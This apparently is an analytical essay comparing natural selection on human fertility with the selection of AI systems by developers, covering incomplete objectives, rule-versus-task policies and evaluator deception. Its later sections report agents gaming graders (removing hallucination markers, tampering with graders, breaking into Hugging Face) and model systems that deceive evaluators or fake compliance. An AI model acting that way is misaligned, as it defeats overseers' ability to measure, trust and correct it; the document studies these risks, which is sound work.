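Most estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations fall between 0.2 and 0.4. They come mainly from studies of twins and families, though Tropf and colleagues also found a genetic influence in 2015 by comparing unrelated people. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before the fall in births and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. One explanation is that selection had already removed most of the genetic differences that affected family size under the old conditions, and that other differences, such as how much people wanted children, began to matter when conditions changed. If so, the change that broke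 the old proxy may also have provided the variation selection needs to correct it. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) expect the rise in heritability to be temporary, because high-fertility genotypes will become dominant.

This kind of repair could work without making anyone care about fitness. Births would rise if people became fonder of babies or more careless with contraception.

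A serious weakness of the forecast is that, in countries that have completed their fall in births, the model's fertility tends to rise however low it already is. Working back from 2.46 at 0.3 per generation gives Europe a fertility rate of roughly 1.7 in 2025, but the actual rate was about 1.4.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, make a more general objection. A group with large families can still shrink if too many of its children choose small ones. Let F be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and p the chance that each daughter keeps her mother's high fertility. If daughters of low-fertility women never switch, the population eventually declines whenever

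pF < 1

In the main example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom also have high fertility. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, 25% of whom have high fertility. This population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though daughters clearly resemble their mothers. The result is sensitive to the exact numbers, since the population would grow if 82% of the high-fertility women's daughters had high fertility instead of 80%.

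Arenberg and colleagues also show that fertility is falling in groups where it is still high. Women born more recently had fewer children by age 30 in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 subgroups of Indian women. Among religious women in the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, much as it did among other women.

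These findings don't show that selection has stopped. Fixed chances of switching describe the spread of customs better than the inheritance of genes, and selection could be raising fertility while cultural change lowers it faster. Since the 1960s, world fertility has fallen by about 1.4 births per woman per generation, nearly five times as fast as selection raises it in Collins and Page's model. A rebound in fertility is therefore plausible if the cultural decline slows, but selection is unlikely to have caught up with contraception and modern family life by 2060.

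### Faster correction

The fertility model starts with plenty of useful variation. Selection is much slower when the behaviour that suits the new conditions is rare. Lo and Zhao (2026) show this in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* with a choice between two actions. Only one action pays off in each generation, and the chance that the first one does rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that suits the new odds. They simulate how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it lost.

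They compare selection alone with two faster processes. In one, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned, which closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. In the other, each generation also tries a random improvement to its own behaviour before learning. The table converts generations into years using figures from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which puts a human generation at 25 to 30 years and a cycle of AI training and deployment at three months to a year.

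| Process | Generations | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone, in humans | 145 | 3,600 to 4,400 years |
| Selection and inherited learning, in AI | 22 | 5.5 to 22 years |
| Selection, learning and search, in AI | 6.2 | 1.5 to 6 years |

The ranking matters more than the exact numbers because Lo and Zhao chose the rates of learning and search for illustration. Developers can also retrain an existing model without waiting for a new cycle, so a correction may take only weeks.

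But fast correction doesn't help if it aims at the wrong target. When an evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model is mistaken about the best behaviour, the agents approach the wrong target as fast as they would approach the right one, and more search only gets them there sooner. Selection on actual reproductive success eventually removes the error, but only because some individuals had the right behaviour all along.

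Small errors can last a very long time. Suppose that the right share of individuals choosing the first action is 60%, but the evaluator aims for 55%. Individuals with the right behaviour then increase relative to the others by only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 1,800 generations to become half of the population.

Natural selection has an advantage over developers because it doesn't have to measure fitness. The number of surviving descendants directly determines which genes spread. An animal can fool its rivals and mates, but it can't spread its genes by only appearing to have descendants. Developers have to rely on tests and ratings, which a system may satisfy without doing what they want. They can act faster than natural selection, but this helps only if they notice that something has gone wrong, can measure what they actually want, and still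 control which systems people train and copy.

### Objectives that nobody can complete in advance

Even developers who meet these conditions can't expect to write the correct objective once and leave it alone. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. Most contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the same is true of the objectives people give AI systems.

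Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention. Law, custom and common sense fill in what the employer left out. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. On this view, developers should expect gaps in any objective, and an AI needs some way to learn what people would want in cases the objective doesn't cover.

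*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models one way it might learn this. The agent sometimes has to choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and many copies of it face the same choice at once. In each generation, people choose one of the two actions to reward across all copies. Copies that took the rewarded action produce a fixed number of new copies, and the rest produce none.

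Suppose people reward completing the task in 80% of generations and observing the rule in 20%. A copy that always completes the task earns a reward 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time people reward the rule, which happens after five generations on average. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% observe the rule. These copies earn a reward only 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but part of the lineage survives every generation. The gene whose bearers all faced the same coin toss lost out for the same reason.

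More generally, let p be how often people reward the task and f the share of copies that complete it. Compared with the best mixture, the lineage's logarithmic growth rate falls by

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when f = p. If 90% of the copies complete the task when 80% would be best, the loss is about 0.044 per generation. After 100 generations, the lineage would be about 1/85 the size of one that matched the rewards.

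People might not want an agent that behaves this way. In this example, always completing the task would be best if each copy's reward depended on a separate decision. Someone who cares only about getting the answer more likely to be right from one copy would also prefer an agent that always completes the task. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can learn what its environment rewards without learning what people ought to value.

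### Three ways to settle a conflict

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for an agent that has to choose between completing its task and following a rule. The task-only policy, which always completes the task, grows fastest in a sandbox, a training environment whose automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished. It soon dies out among people who sometimes reward following the rule instead.

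A fixed linear policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights. It is more likely to choose whichever has the higher weighted value. If the task has any weight, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh the rule, even where people never want the agent to break it. An assistant with this policy would almost certainly share a secret document if the request were urgent enough. Giving the task no weight would prevent this but would make the agent neglect tasks that people usually want done.

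A learned policy keeps a separate record for each situation. If the agent has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task k times, it completes the task with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent an agent that starts equally likely to do either. In a simulation with 144 situations, this policy did better than the best fixed weights after meeting each situation about nine times. It learned to compromise where people were divided and to follow the rule almost always where people never rewarded breaking it. But in a situation it has never met, it has only its starting probability of one half.

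An agent that can learn good conduct from rewards can also unlearn it when the rewards change. Suppose it has met one situation 100 times among people, who always rewarded it for following the rule, and then enters a sandbox that always rewards it for completing the task instead. The table shows how many sandbox exposures it takes before at least half of its copies break the rule, and how many before an evaluator who checks one copy per exposure will probably have seen a violation.

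| Memory | Earlier exposures among people | Until half break the rule | Until a violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Moves 10% of the way towards each new result | Any large number | 7 | 5 |

With full memory, undoing good conduct takes about as many lessons as teaching it did, but isolated violations start much sooner, especially when more copies are running. After 1,000 exposures among people, an evaluator watching 100 copies would probably see a violation by the fourth sandbox exposure. That could be a useful early warning, but only if the agent doesn't behave better when someone is watching.

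To fix a proxy quickly, developers need an agent with a short memory, meaning one that later training can easily change. But a later round of careless training can corrupt that agent just as easily and undo the fix.

Brennan and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks. A network that kept practising on its whole history had a 12% chance of breaking the rule after 21 sandbox exposures per situation, while similar networks that trained only on the newest result had a more than 97% chance after three or four. It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, because the benefit of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller model.

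Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition, which no sandbox can undo. This would be the safest choice if they were certain that people would never want the prohibited action. But if people rewarded that action 5% of the time, the lineage would disappear after 20 exposures on average. Experience could not correct the mistake, because the agent would never try the prohibited action.

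### Systems that fool their evaluators

The learned policy depends on people rewarding what actually happened. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors and may affect how people judge them. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, but not what those descendants are like. Fitness here means that computing power.

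Fitness doesn't have to increase in this model, since a system could keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. But higher fitness isn't necessarily desirable. If being useful and deceiving evaluators each add to a system's fitness, selection favours systems that do both, because deception brings even a useful system more computing power.

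Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement, which would remove the benefit of charming a human judge. But an automatic test can be just as easy to cheat. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. Evaluators used markers in the logs to detect when an agent had hallucinated using a tool, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

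In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in a capability evaluation. Brennan and colleagues recount that investigators found much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform widely used by AI developers. The case shows that a developer can't assume a grader will stay out of an agent's reach. It doesn't show that selection had favoured deception, because the investigators couldn't tell how the agents had acquired their behaviour.

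In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated selection based on an imperfect test. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a separate true value. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher test scores contribute more to the next generation.

In one version, Eicher drew 10% of the beliefs from a deceptive group, and by the end about 32% of the survivors were deceptive. Part of the increase may come from the counting method, because the final figure also includes harmful beliefs with good scores from the other groups. Still, the test couldn't remove beliefs that scored as well as good ones. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when Eicher combined better evaluators, changing tests and mutations that introduced new beliefs. Improving the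 test once may therefore not be enough, as one would expect from the comparison with incomplete contracts.

### When helping people survives selection

Developers with a good test also need to keep deciding which systems multiply. Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence includes AI systems that can increasingly maintain and copy themselves. An aligned system spends a fraction of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies. To keep aligned systems in existence, people have to direct their support to the systems that helped them, because self-directed rivals also benefit from a larger or richer human population.

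Suppose that people reward an aligned system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If the reward is worth a fraction B of a system's normal resources, selection favours helping people all the time when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. If s is 90% and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

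If helping isn't rewarded in normal times, it can survive only as insurance. A fault in shared software or hardware may strike every copy in a lineage at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. If such a fault occurs in 2% of generations and helping lowers fitness by 10%, selection favours helping at most 20% of the time, even if people make no mistakes and systems can't recover by themselves. Helping disappears altogether if people's accuracy is below about 86%, or if the systems' own ability to recover is at least about a fifth of what people provide.

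These conditions can weaken over time. Once systems can protect themselves with fewer resources by investing in their own recovery than by helping people, selection favors investing in recovery instead. As the number of AI systems grows, each may also get a smaller share of the help that people can give. People may stop checking which systems deserve support, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits when somebody else does it.

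The last of these dangers is probably easier to avoid in practice than in the model. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited trait, so it spreads only if it leads to more children. Governments can pay for inspections out of taxes. They can also change a policy within a human generation, a period in which AI systems may go through 25 to 120 cycles of their own.

Restrictions on self-directed systems can also help, but only if people can recognise those systems. When evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties may give a system more to gain from evading control or faking compliance than from helping. If restrictions do produce helpful systems, that helpfulness gradually disappears after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.
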